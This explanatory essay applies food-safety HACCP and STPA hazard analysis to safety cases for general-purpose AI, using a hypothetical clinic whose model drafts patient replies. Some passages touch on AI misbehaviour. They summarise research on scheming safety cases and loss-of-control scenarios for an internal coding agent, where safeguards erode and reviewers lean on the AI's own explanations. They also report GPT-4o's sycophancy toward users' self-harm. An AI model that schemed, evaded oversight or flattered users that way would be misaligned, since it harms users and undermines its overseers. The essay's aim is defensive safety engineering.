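# Hazard analysis, control points and monitoring limits in safety cases for general-purpose AI

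## Safety cases and the food-safety method of hazards, control points and limits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars. In the last few years, researchers have begun to sketch them for general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can do many tasks, including ones their developer did not plan for.

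Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP (pronounced "hassip"), is the food industry's preventive method for controlling hazards during production. A company lists what could make its food dangerous, finds the steps where it can control each danger, sets a measurable limit at those steps, takes measurements, and acts when a measurement falls outside the limit. A safety case for AI could use the same method for its working parts. The food industry has decades of practice with HACCP, but there appears to be no published HACCP plan for a general-purpose AI system, so applying the method to AI rests on reasoning by analogy.

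### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965 for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers use the idea. Other industries adopted it later, including car-making, healthcare and the management of high-rise buildings. The paper quotes a definition that ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore covers only an operating domain, which is the stated range of users, tasks and conditions for which someone has shown the system to be safe.

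A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that somebody could dispute, for example that an aircraft engine keeps running after it sucks in a bird. Evidence is the information offered to support the claim, such as test results or operating records. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for example that the test birds weighed as much as the birds around real airports and that the tested engine has the same blades as the engines on aircraft. In a large safety case, claims support other claims, and engineers often draw the structure as a diagram.

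A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI framework that presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. A reader of such a framework learns that the tests went well, but has to guess why those tests are enough to establish the claim.

Good test results alone make a weak safety case. The same paper argues that an aircraft is safe because its engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, not because it flew safely in tests. Bird-strike tests are one step among many. In most safety cases for AI so far, the developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour, finds none, and concludes that release is safe. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to start with development, continue until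 the system is retired, and reflect systematic risk management, in which developers identify hazards, control and monitor them, and say what level of risk is acceptable. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without scrutiny.

AI developers can fairly reply that engineers know what makes a wing strong, but nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about which design decisions make a model safe. It is still reasonable to ask developers to account for safety one hazard at a time, and food producers have an established procedure for doing so.

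### How food producers stopped relying on tests

HACCP began with food for astronauts. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) dates its start to 1959, when the food company Pillsbury joined the US space programme as a contractor. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* dates the partnership to the early 1960s. Paul Lachance led the food work at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, and the microbiologist Howard Bauman led Pillsbury's side. Scientists from the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, worked with both.

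Lachance set strict limits on pathogens, the microbes that cause disease. At first the team enforced quality by testing finished food, and early in the Gemini flights it destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. Stier and Sperber write that, to be sure the food was safe, manufacturers also had to test so much of it that little was left to eat.

Even with food to spare, a laboratory would have struggled to detect rare contamination. Suppose, for illustration, that one serving in a thousand carries the bacterium Salmonella, and that a laboratory tests 60 servings picked at random. The chance that all 60 come back clean is 0.999 to the power of 60, or about 94%. The laboratory would have to test about 3,000 servings for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad one. The US National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), a body of government, industry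 and academic experts, warns in its *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) that sampling can seldom detect low levels of pathogens reliably, because it requires too many samples, and that an inadequate sampling scheme can give its users a false sense of security.

The solution came from failure modes and effects analysis, a technique the Army already used, in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail and what would follow. From 1963 the Apollo Program Office issued reliability guidelines that drew on this technique. The guidelines were mainly for spacecraft hardware, but food also counted as mission-critical, so Lachance and Bauman had to apply them to meals. They arrived at three principles: analyse the hazards, identify the points in production where someone can control them, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. NASA also required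 meticulous records.

Pillsbury extended the method to ordinary groceries after glass was found in its farina, a cereal that many parents fed to infants. The company presented HACCP at a national conference in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners themselves petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulation. The FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors, who spent 11 days in lectures and 10 days evaluating canning plants. The agency published its canned-food rules in 1973. As it gained experience with the method, Pillsbury added two principles, critical limits and corrective actions.

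In 1985, a National Academy of Sciences report found that testing finished products was not an effective way to protect consumers, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. The space-food team had reached the same conclusion a generation earlier. The report also led to the creation of the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF). That committee and its international counterpart, the Codex Committee on Food Hygiene, added verification and documentation, bringing the number of principles to seven, and harmonised their texts in 1997.

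By then the method was becoming law in the United States. The FDA published its seafood rule on December 18, 1995, according to its *Questions and Answers on HACCP Regulation for Fish and Fishery Products* (1999). The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, issued the rule for meat and poultry, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). It followed an E. coli outbreak in 1993, after which the meat industry lobbied for regulation to win back its customers. Juice came under HACCP in 2001. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004* (2004) requires food businesses to run permanent procedures based on the HACCP principles. It exempts farms and other primary producers, and food processors had until 2006 to comply.

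It is hard to say how much safer this made food, because health authorities became better at detecting outbreaks over the same years. An FDA adviser told NASA that between the early to mid-1990s and the early 2000s, the number of known Salmonella outbreaks generally rose, while the number of confirmed cases from those outbreaks fell. This is consistent with food having become safer but doesn't prove it.

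The rules also shifted the job of explaining safety decisions from the government to companies. A vice president at the turkey producer Butterball told NASA that companies used to ask the government what to do about a problem, but now they decide for themselves and have to justify the decision. Safety cases grew out of the same kind of regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show how the goal is met.

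### The seven principles, applied to cooked chicken

Before applying the first principle, the company assembles a team, describes the food and the people who will eat it, draws a flow diagram of every production step, and walks through the plant to check the diagram. It also needs prerequisite programmes, such as cleaning, pest control and staff training. Stier and Sperber attribute most of the food-safety failures that still occur to lapses in this groundwork, not to defects in HACCP. The example that follows therefore assumes a clean, well-run plant that cooks chicken pieces and sells them ready to eat.

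The first principle is to conduct a hazard analysis. Under NACMCF's definition, a hazard can be biological, chemical or physical, and it must be "reasonably likely" to make people ill or injure them if nobody controls it. In the chicken plant, Salmonella is a hazard, dirty slaughterhouse equipment may be its cause, and a customer's illness is the harm. Separating the three is useful because a plant can often control a hazard without knowing its cause. Similarly, a hazard for an AI system is a state or output that can lead to harm if nothing stops it.

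The team first lists every hazard it can think of at each step of the flow diagram. It then judges each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and keeps those that the plan must control. NACMCF warns that if the team misses a hazard that needs control, the plan will not be effective, however well the staff follow it.

The international food code, Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969, last revised in 2022), also calls for the team to consider a product's known unintended uses as well as its intended ones. Its example is a soup mix that the maker expects customers to cook, but many stir it uncooked into a dip for chips.

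Next the team determines the critical control points, which are the steps where the plant can apply control and where that control is essential to prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Refrigerating the raw chicken slows the growth of Salmonella, but the bacteria survive. Cooking kills them and no later step in this plant does, so cooking is the critical control point. Under the Codex Alimentarius guidance, a step does not qualify if the plant can apply the control measure later in the process instead. If the plant cannot control a significant hazard at any step, the company should change the product or the process.

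The third element is the critical limit, the measured value at a critical control point that separates acceptable from unacceptable operation. For poultry, FSIS's *Information on Validation of Labeled Cooking Instructions* gives an internal temperature of 165 °F (74 °C), which the agency has determined will achieve at least a "7-log" reduction of Salmonella. Each log is a factor of ten, so at most one bacterium in ten million survives. Nobody on the production line can see how many bacteria survive, but a cook can read a thermometer, so microbiologists calculate the temperature that achieves the required reduction. Some plants instead set limits on the cooking conditions that determine the internal temperature. In NACMCF's example of beef patties, one factory measures the temperature inside the meat, while another sets limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and patty thickness that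 together guarantee it.

A careful plant will also set an operating limit, a stricter value that lets the staff act before they pass the critical limit. Here it might be 170 °F, to take an illustrative figure. (NACMCF uses the similar phrase "operational limits" for something else, namely limits that a plant sets for reasons other than safety.)

The fourth principle is monitoring, which means taking planned measurements at a control point to show whether it is within its limit. In the chicken plant, a worker or an automatic probe takes the temperature of the thickest pieces as they leave the oven. NACMCF prefers continuous measurement where feasible, and physical or chemical measurements over microbiological tests, which take too long to guide a running production line. Dairies likewise rely on the time and temperature of heating to make pasteurised milk safe, rather than on testing the finished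 milk for surviving pathogens. Monitoring also shows trends. Readings that fall from 172 °F to 170 °F and then 168 °F are all within the critical limit, but the decline is a reason to check the oven.

The fifth principle is corrective action. The plant writes down in advance how it will restore control when a reading breaks the limit, and what it will do with the food that has already gone through. Suppose the probe reads 161 °F at two o'clock and the last good reading was at half past one. The plant has to treat everything it cooked in that half hour as suspect, hold it back, and then cook it again or destroy it. Meanwhile, someone finds that the belt was running too fast and slows it down. A longer gap between measurements therefore puts more chicken in doubt after each failure, and if the suspect pieces have already left on a lorry, the plant faces a recall.

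The sixth principle covers validation and verification. Validation means gathering evidence in advance that staying within the limits controls the hazard. For the chicken, this would include the science behind 165 °F and trials showing that this oven heats the coldest part of the largest piece to that temperature. Verification means checking later that the plant is following the plan and that the plan is working. Someone other than the person who takes the readings reviews the records, calibrates the thermometers and occasionally sends a sample to a laboratory. HACCP therefore still includes finished-product testing, but as a check on the system and no longer as the main defence.

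Calibration also affects whether a second thermometer adds any protection. If the plant calibrates both thermometers against the same faulty reference, undercooked chicken will pass both checks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

FSIS's *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* describes plants that cooked poultry by a table the agency had made for beef. The table was sound for beef, and the plants may have followed it exactly, but they could have been undercooking their products because nobody had validated its limits for controlling Salmonella in chicken.

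The last step is to keep records of the hazard analysis and the reasons for it, the scientific basis of each limit, the temperature log, and every deviation and what the staff did about it. An FDA adviser told NASA that before HACCP, inspectors saw only the plant's condition on the day they visited, whereas records better show whether it is consistently in control. In safety-case terms, the claim is that the chicken from this line is safe to eat, the hazard analysis supplies much of the argument, and the records are the evidence.

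### Why general-purpose AI is a candidate

A general-purpose model composes a new output for each request, and tests can cover only a small fraction of what people will ask. Its evaluators are in much the same position as the laboratory with its 60 servings. If a dangerous answer comes up once in many thousands of conversations, evaluators should expect clean test results whether or not the model is safe. This is the main reason to consider a method whose inventors had given up on proving safety by testing the finished product.

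The parallel with food isn't exact, because AI answers can be checked without destroying them. Testing a piece of chicken for Salmonella destroys it, but a company could in principle screen every answer before anyone sees it. That screen would itself be a control step, and it would let some bad answers through. As in HACCP, someone would have to decide how many are acceptable, and someone would have to show that the screen works on the material it will meet.

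One of the two most important differences is that the product changes. The European Union regulation requires a food business to review its HACCP procedure when it modifies its product, its process or any step. This duty makes sense for a plant, which knows when it has bought a new oven. In AI, the developer, who builds and updates the model, is often a separate organisation from the deployer, who uses it in a product or an organisation. The developer can replace the model while the deployer's plan stays the same. The deployer is then relying on a plan made for a different product, like the plants that cooked chicken by the beef table.

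The other difference is that a general-purpose model's uses are open-ended. HACCP's strength comes from its narrow scope. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three plants in North America, and each has its own HACCP plan because the hazards depend on the production line as well as the cereal. People may use soup mix in unexpected ways, but someone nearly always eats it. A general-purpose model has no comparable end point from which a team could work backwards to a complete list of hazards.

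Both differences would arise at a hypothetical clinic that uses an outside developer's general-purpose model to draft replies to patients' messages. The developer may update the model at any time, and a patient who writes about a repeat prescription may mention chest pain in the last line.

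## What counts as a hazard when an AI system has no single purpose

Suppose the clinic's model drafts a good reply about the repeat prescription but ignores the chest pain. The reply would be fine if the patient had written only about the prescription, but it could contribute to this patient's death. Salmonella in ready-to-eat chicken is a hazard whoever buys it, but whether an AI system's output is a hazard often depends on who asked for it and why. The clinic therefore has to define "hazard" before it can list any.

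### Hazard, cause, harm and risk

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss, meaning harm, under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For example, the designers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard, a cracked pipe could be its cause, and illness in the city would be the loss. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so it can rise while the hazard stays the same, for instance if the city grows.

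A state that the system must be in to do its job does not count as a hazard. For example, an aircraft in flight can crash, but an airline cannot treat flying as something to prevent.

The exclusion affects how a developer should describe fabricated facts. Suppose someone asks a model for research on a drug and it invents a journal article. The cause is that the model can compose plausible text whether or not it has the information, and the harm comes if a reader acts on the article. The developer can describe the hazard as "the model presents an invented fact as true to someone who wants information", which is a state the developer can try to prevent. "The model makes things up" is a poor description because a general-purpose model has to make things up when a user asks for a short story.

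A model drafting a reply to a patient who takes 5 mg of a drug might write 50 mg. If the team is analysing the drafting tool, the hazard is the wrong draft, which exists as soon as the model writes it, even if a clinician later catches the mistake. If the team is analysing the whole clinic, the hazard is wrong advice reaching a patient, and the draft is one possible cause, as is a clinician's typing error. Either choice works if the team states it and uses it consistently. The risk depends on the drug, since a tenfold overdose of vitamin C is usually harmless but a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner can kill.

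A dangerous capability can be a hazard even if nobody has used it. For example, a model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon although no user has ever asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, ties some hazards to such capabilities, which evaluators must elicit from the model to assess. It treats the model's propensity to use them as evidence of how likely harm is. This fits the definition of a hazard, because a drum of solvent beside a heater is a hazard before any fire starts. Much of the same biology is useful to medical researchers, so the developer again needs a narrower description, such as "members of the public can get working help towards a biological weapon".

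The last case is a clinician who has seen 200 good drafts in a row and now approves them unread. Leveson and Thomas would call this excessive trust a cause, not a hazard. They list "operator is distracted" among the causes that beginners mistake for hazards, and excessive trust hurts nobody while the drafts are right. It still deserves attention because it is a common-cause failure, which weakens the check on every hazard at once. Invented facts, wrong doses and missed chest pain would all get past a clinician who doesn't read the drafts.

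Researchers do not always agree on where a hazard ends and a harm begins. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report that most writers treat losing control of an AI system as a hazardous state, while others count it as a psychological harm in itself. If loss of control is a hazard, the developer's safety case can point to safeguards that would stop it from hurting anyone, but if it is already a harm, the safety case has to show that it won't happen.

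### Lists, failure modes and control

The quickest way to find hazards is to start from an existing list. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) contains one compiled from the literature, though the list's first version follows the needs of a single industrial use case and mainly covers deep neural networks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes a form with columns for each hazard's source, trigger, application, users and possible effects. An empty column prompts the team to think of cases it would otherwise miss. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts a checklist of typical requirements for a machine-learning component, but calls for experts to check whether every item is relevant and whether the list is sufficient.

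A hazard list for a clinic that uses a general-purpose model to draft replies to patients would probably include fabricated facts, privacy leaks and biased answers. It would probably omit the delay that can occur when a patient requests a repeat prescription and mentions chest pain in the same message. The clinic's software sorts messages by subject and puts repeat prescriptions in a queue that staff answer within two days. The model drafts a correct answer about the prescription, but staff may not read about the chest pain until they reach the message in the queue. This hazard comes from the combination of a sorting rule, a queue and a drafting tool, and another clinic would combine them differently.

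Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the part-by-part technique that the space-food team borrowed from the Army, is more systematic. At the clinic, the records lookup might return another patient's medicines, the model might invent a dose, or the send button might do nothing. An FMEA would find the invented dose but could easily miss the chest pain in the queue, because the sorting software, the model and the staff all did what the clinic had specified.

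Leveson and Thomas trace this weakness to the assumptions behind any part-by-part analysis. Such an analysis assumes that components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them, and that their interactions can be studied in pairs. These assumptions failed on car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Although every component worked, the ferries' movement caused the cars to disable themselves, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

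System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask who or what keeps the system within safe bounds, what instructions they give and what information they get back, then look for ways that control could be inadequate even if nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, but as its developers they are not neutral. Because components do sometimes fail, a clinic could reasonably use a list to get started, FMEA for its software and STPA for how everything fits together.

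### STPA applied to the clinic

The clinic is hypothetical, and so are the details of this analysis, but the four steps are those of the handbook.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. The clinic's patients, staff and owners agree on two losses: a patient dies or suffers an injury (L1), and a patient's private information gets out (L2). The team then describes each hazard as a state of the whole clinic and links it to a loss:

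- H1: The clinic gives a patient medication advice that is wrong for that patient (L1).
- H2: A patient who reports urgent symptoms does not get an urgent response (L1).
- H3: The clinic sends a patient's information to someone else (L2).

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this level, so that reviewers can see what is missing. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because a hazard such as "the clinic sends an unsafe reply" doesn't specify what would make the reply unsafe. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "every patient who reports urgent symptoms must get an urgent response". The team can add constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if the clinic has sent wrong advice, it must find out and reach the patient.

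Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The manager sets staffing levels, writes the model's standing instructions and can switch the tool off. The model drafts replies, and the clinician approves, edits or discards them. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the current situation, which may be wrong. Drawing the diagram can reveal gaps, such as here, where the clinician gets no feedback after sending a reply, so nobody learns of a wrong dose unless the patient calls.

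In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. It checks every command against four types of unsafe control action. The table shows this check for the clinician's approval of a draft.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician approves no reply when a patient has reported chest pain | H2 |
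| Given | The clinician approves a draft when its dose is wrong for the patient | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The clinician approves advice to call an ambulance two days after the patient wrote | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because an approval has no duration | None |

The fourth type would apply to a continuous action, such as a period of double-checking that the manager ends too soon. Each entry describes the real situation, not what the clinician believes about it. The team keeps an entry even if a safeguard exists, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard doesn't work.

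The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. Suppose a patient left hospital on Monday with a lower dose, and the hospital's letter has not yet reached the clinic. The model drafts a reply from the old medication list. The clinician sees a fluent draft based on the patient's own record, assumes the dose is current, and approves it. The error occurs even though the model copied the record accurately and the clinician followed the procedure. One possible remedy is to show the date of the medication list beside the draft.

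Other scenarios start from a correct command that has no effect. The clinician might approve the right urgent advice, but the patient doesn't open the online portal containing it until evening. Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing scenarios to single factors such as "outdated record" or "excessive trust", because the danger often comes from how several factors combine.

### What happened when researchers tried STPA on AI

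Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three real AI projects and used the experience to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They chose systems that differ in technology and human involvement. In the Netherlands, a linear regression model predicts sepsis in premature babies and alerts a clinician, who makes the decision. In Canada, researchers are developing a system that learns by trial and error to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no human in the loop. The third system is text-to-image software that artists use to storyboard videos.

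The lead author did each analysis. For the sepsis model, she relied mainly on a published paper and also met the developer and data scientist. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image software, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. She then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

The third and fourth steps of STPA carried over with little change, but the first needed rethinking. Deaths were unlikely in the storyboard case, so the losses were things like creativity, diversity and reputation. The researchers also had trouble drawing a boundary around the model, because developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns. They drew boundaries around activities instead, such as data collection, model development and use. Each case had three boundaries and a control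 diagram for each, making nine diagrams in all.

Their solution for the image software is the most relevant to general-purpose AI. They drew the boundary around making and publishing one particular output, such as a storyboard, where the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all offer some control. They judged "use of the demo" too vague a boundary because nobody could tell which hazards were controllable within it. The same approach would work for the clinic. An analyst can analyse a system with no single purpose one purpose at a time, though this leaves out any use that nobody thought to analyse.

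A second complication is that an AI system can change places in the control diagram. The sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. The clinic's drafting tool could change places in the same way if the manager allowed only 20 seconds to review each draft.

The unsafe actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, such as a pump that delivers too little insulin; poor decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen filter threshold; and poor communication between teams. In one recurring scenario, the people who built a model had no feedback channel to those who had collected its data. In another, a model's abilities changed faster than the safeguards around it.

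In the sepsis case, a clinician could misdiagnose a baby after trusting or misreading an imperfect alert. Rismani and colleagues argue that an accuracy or fairness audit of the model alone would miss this hazard. Their argument is plausible, but they don't report testing STPA and such an audit side by side. They also acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all AI, and that the analyst's views affect the result.

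### Handing the analysis to a language model

STPA takes a lot of expert time, so several groups have tried to automate parts of it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool in which language models complete STPA tasks. The paper reports high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had already written.

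Hong, Timperley and Kästner used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). With its help, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The analysis of losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. It turned up some hazards they would not have thought of, such as the chatbot recommending trails in dangerous conditions.

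Fifty hazards is still several times the number Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some do not meet their definition. For example, one listed hazard is that the system has no central dashboard for monitoring its performance, but this is a missing safeguard that harms people only if something else goes wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warn that developers without safety training may rely too heavily on the model and do a superficial analysis.

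*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Runs with models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, which is a lot for a person to check. The tool also derives the slots from a control structure that the model writes freely. If the model leaves out, for example, a hospital that changes a patient's prescription, there will be no slots for the hospital.

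Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse itself and compared the results with a list of 29 safety principles for such tools. A strong pair of models recovered 26 of them and a weaker pair 15, so the choice of model matters. But the list came from applying STPA to the same kind of tool, so a high score shows consistency more than completeness. In an earlier experiment, coverage seemed to jump to 100%, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under fixed settings.

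An outsider may be unable to tell how much thought went into an analysis. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) points out that an FMEA table that records careful human reasoning can look identical to one in which a person only edited failure modes that an AI system suggested. An assessor therefore has to ask where the entries came from and how well the AI system performs on comparable work.

### Three methods applied to one coding agent

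In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on a single scenario, in which a generic AI company uses its own model to write and run code internally. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents. They set FMEA aside as poorly suited to risks that arise between components.

One study applied Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA and designed for early plans, to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. The frameworks describe several important actions, including assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the AI system, without specifying who performs them. They identify who can expand a deployment but not who can scale it back. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, so the finding concerns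 what an outsider can verify.

The STPA identified six losses and eight hazards. In some of its scenarios, a person correctly decides to stop the AI system, but the harm has already happened because the warning arrived late or approval took too long. Checking whether the company has a stop command would have missed these delays.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from the ordinary variation in how people work. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe how safeguards could weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. Staff grant one reasonable exception after another, and the amount of code grows while the number of reviewers doesn't. The same pressures act on every safeguard, so the safeguards all weaken together. Reviewers may also check the code less independently because they read the AI system's explanation alongside it. The clinic's safeguards could weaken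 in the same way if its manager cut review time a little after each month without complaints.

Nobody has yet shown that these patterns occur in practice. FRAM is meant for observing real work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They dropped two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. Within those limits, the comparison is a good argument for using more than one method, since each revealed different kinds of problems.

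### How to tell whether the list is complete

A HACCP plan is only as good as its list of hazards, but *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that no agreed procedure ensures that an analysis of AI threats is complete.

Leveson and Thomas call STPA's four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", so a team that checks all four for every command in its diagram has covered every type for those commands. The analysis can still miss people or commands left out of the diagram, and losses that nobody named. If the team finds an unsafe action that leads to none of its listed hazards, the list is probably missing one.

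Choosing which losses to include is partly a decision about whose interests count, because a list that is complete for the developer's purposes can omit what worries the clinic's patients most. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety cases about AI alignment focus on catastrophic misalignment and related dangers such as biological weapons, while safety engineers in other fields increasingly include some psychological harm. They also ask who should decide which hazards belong in a safety case if a regulator will evaluate it.

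Independent analysts provide better evidence of how complete a hazard list is. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different hazards from the same sources, and Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone has missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards, a second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second analyst found 60% of the first one's hazards. If she found the same share of all hazards, the total is 25. Together they have found 23, so about two are missing.

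This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both analysts tend to miss the same hazards, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Two runs of the same language model might produce almost identical lists that omit the same hazards.

Testing can add hazards to the list but cannot show that the list is complete. *The Singapore Consensus* explains that the worst behaviour found in tests is a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic and was affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

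A developer can still be open about what remains uncertain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model is not capable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. The company had identified possible flaws in its argument but did not quantify the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The review recommends that outside reviewers consider forming their own view of the remaining risk before reading the developer's, to avoid being biased by it.

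### Ranking hazards without likelihoods

A team with a long list of hazards usually decides what to deal with first by scoring each one by severity and likelihood. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* uses such a score, a Hazard Risk Index. Food companies can draw on decades of outbreak records to judge what is "reasonably likely". Many AI hazards have no such records, and Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because numbers based on public information would look more reliable than they were.

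Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking each hazard by the losses it can lead to, which does not require likelihoods. The clinic would then rank wrong medication advice above a misspelt name. But almost anything can lead to a death in a bad enough scenario, so many hazards may end up at the top of the list.

A range is often enough to identify the most serious hazards. Suppose the clinic sends 50,000 replies a year and knows only that between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 contains a dangerous dose. It should expect between 50 such replies a year and one every two years. Even the lower rate is too high to ignore, so the hazard stays on the list, and the clinic can look for better data where it would change a decision.

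If the team cannot estimate even a range for a hazard's likelihood, it should not treat the likelihood as low. The clearest case is a model's unused capability to help someone make a biological weapon. The absence of past misuse shows little about what would happen if someone tried, and the harm could be enormous, so this hazard belongs near the top of the developer's list. The clinic can do very little about it, because the developer decides what the model learns and who else can use it.

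## Which points in an AI system are critical for control

The clinic could control its hazards by changing the model's standing instructions, blocking certain messages, checking drafts with software, or relying on the clinician who approves each reply. It cannot watch all of these controls equally closely, so it has to decide which ones its patients' safety depends on.

### The decision test

Food producers identify critical control points by asking a few questions about each significant hazard at each step. They first ask whether ordinary good practice, such as cleaning, already controls the hazard. If it doesn't, they ask whether a specific control exists at this step, and whether a later step will remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The step is a critical control point if it can control the hazard and no later step will.

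Controlling a hazard sometimes takes two steps. Cooking kills living bacteria but can leave their spores, and rapid cooling stops the spores from growing, so both steps are critical.

The table applies the test to one hazard at the hypothetical clinic, a reply that gives the wrong dose. The answers are illustrative judgements, since nobody appears to have published such an analysis for a real system.

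| Place | Possible control | Could a later step catch a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes unreliable medical texts | Yes, the dose check or the clinician |
| Model training | The developer trains the model to copy doses from the record, not recall them | Yes, the same two |
| System instructions | The manager tells the model never to change a dose | Yes, the same two |
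| Input filter | Software sends questions about doses straight to a pharmacist | Yes, the same two |
| Tool permissions | The model can read the medication list but not edit it | Only if someone notices the altered list |
| Output filter | Software compares each dose in the draft with the record | Yes, the clinician |
| Human review | The clinician checks the dose before sending | No |
| Account action | The manager suspends the tool after an error | No, and the patient already has the advice |

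Taken literally, the test makes the clinician's review the main critical control point, because it is the last step before the patient. (Permission to edit the list matters too, but the clinic can withhold it.) But if the clinician approves drafts unread, the clinic can't rely on this later step to reduce the hazard to an acceptable level, so the software's dose check becomes critical as well. The clinic would need both the dose check and a working review, because the dose check will pass a wrong dose if the record is out of date.

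The answer is different for the patient with chest pain. The clinician would recognise the danger but may not open the message for two days. A later step can control a hazard only if it happens in time, so the critical control point here is the software that sorts incoming messages.

The critical control point for privacy leaks is probably the tool permissions. If the clinic's software lets the model open only the record of the patient who sent the message, the model can't copy another patient's details out of the records, whatever the message asks for. Of the clinic's controls, this is the most like cooking in food safety, because it works however badly the model behaves.

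A developer worried about biological weapons has fewer options. Human review can't stop most answers because nobody reads them before the user does. Removing dangerous biology from the training data could prevent the hazard at its source, but it could also make the model less useful to medical researchers. A user can also still paste in documents that the model never saw in training. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the output filter is the last control before an answer reaches the user. Suspending the user's account comes too late to stop that answer, but it could block later requests, and making a weapon would probably take many.

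If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run the model without filters or an account. The developer can then apply control only in the training data and the training, so both are critical whether or not the controls there work well.

### The objection that some products have no kill step

The test was easiest to apply to foods that already had a reliable step for killing microbes. The National Academies note that the hazards and critical control points in canning and milk pasteurisation had been identified before anyone used the name HACCP. Producers of raw meat had no such step. An adviser to the US Secretary of Agriculture recalls in The National Provisioner, a meat-industry magazine, that at the time of the 1993 E. coli outbreak he expected fewer than 5% of more than 7,000 federally inspected plants to have HACCP programmes.

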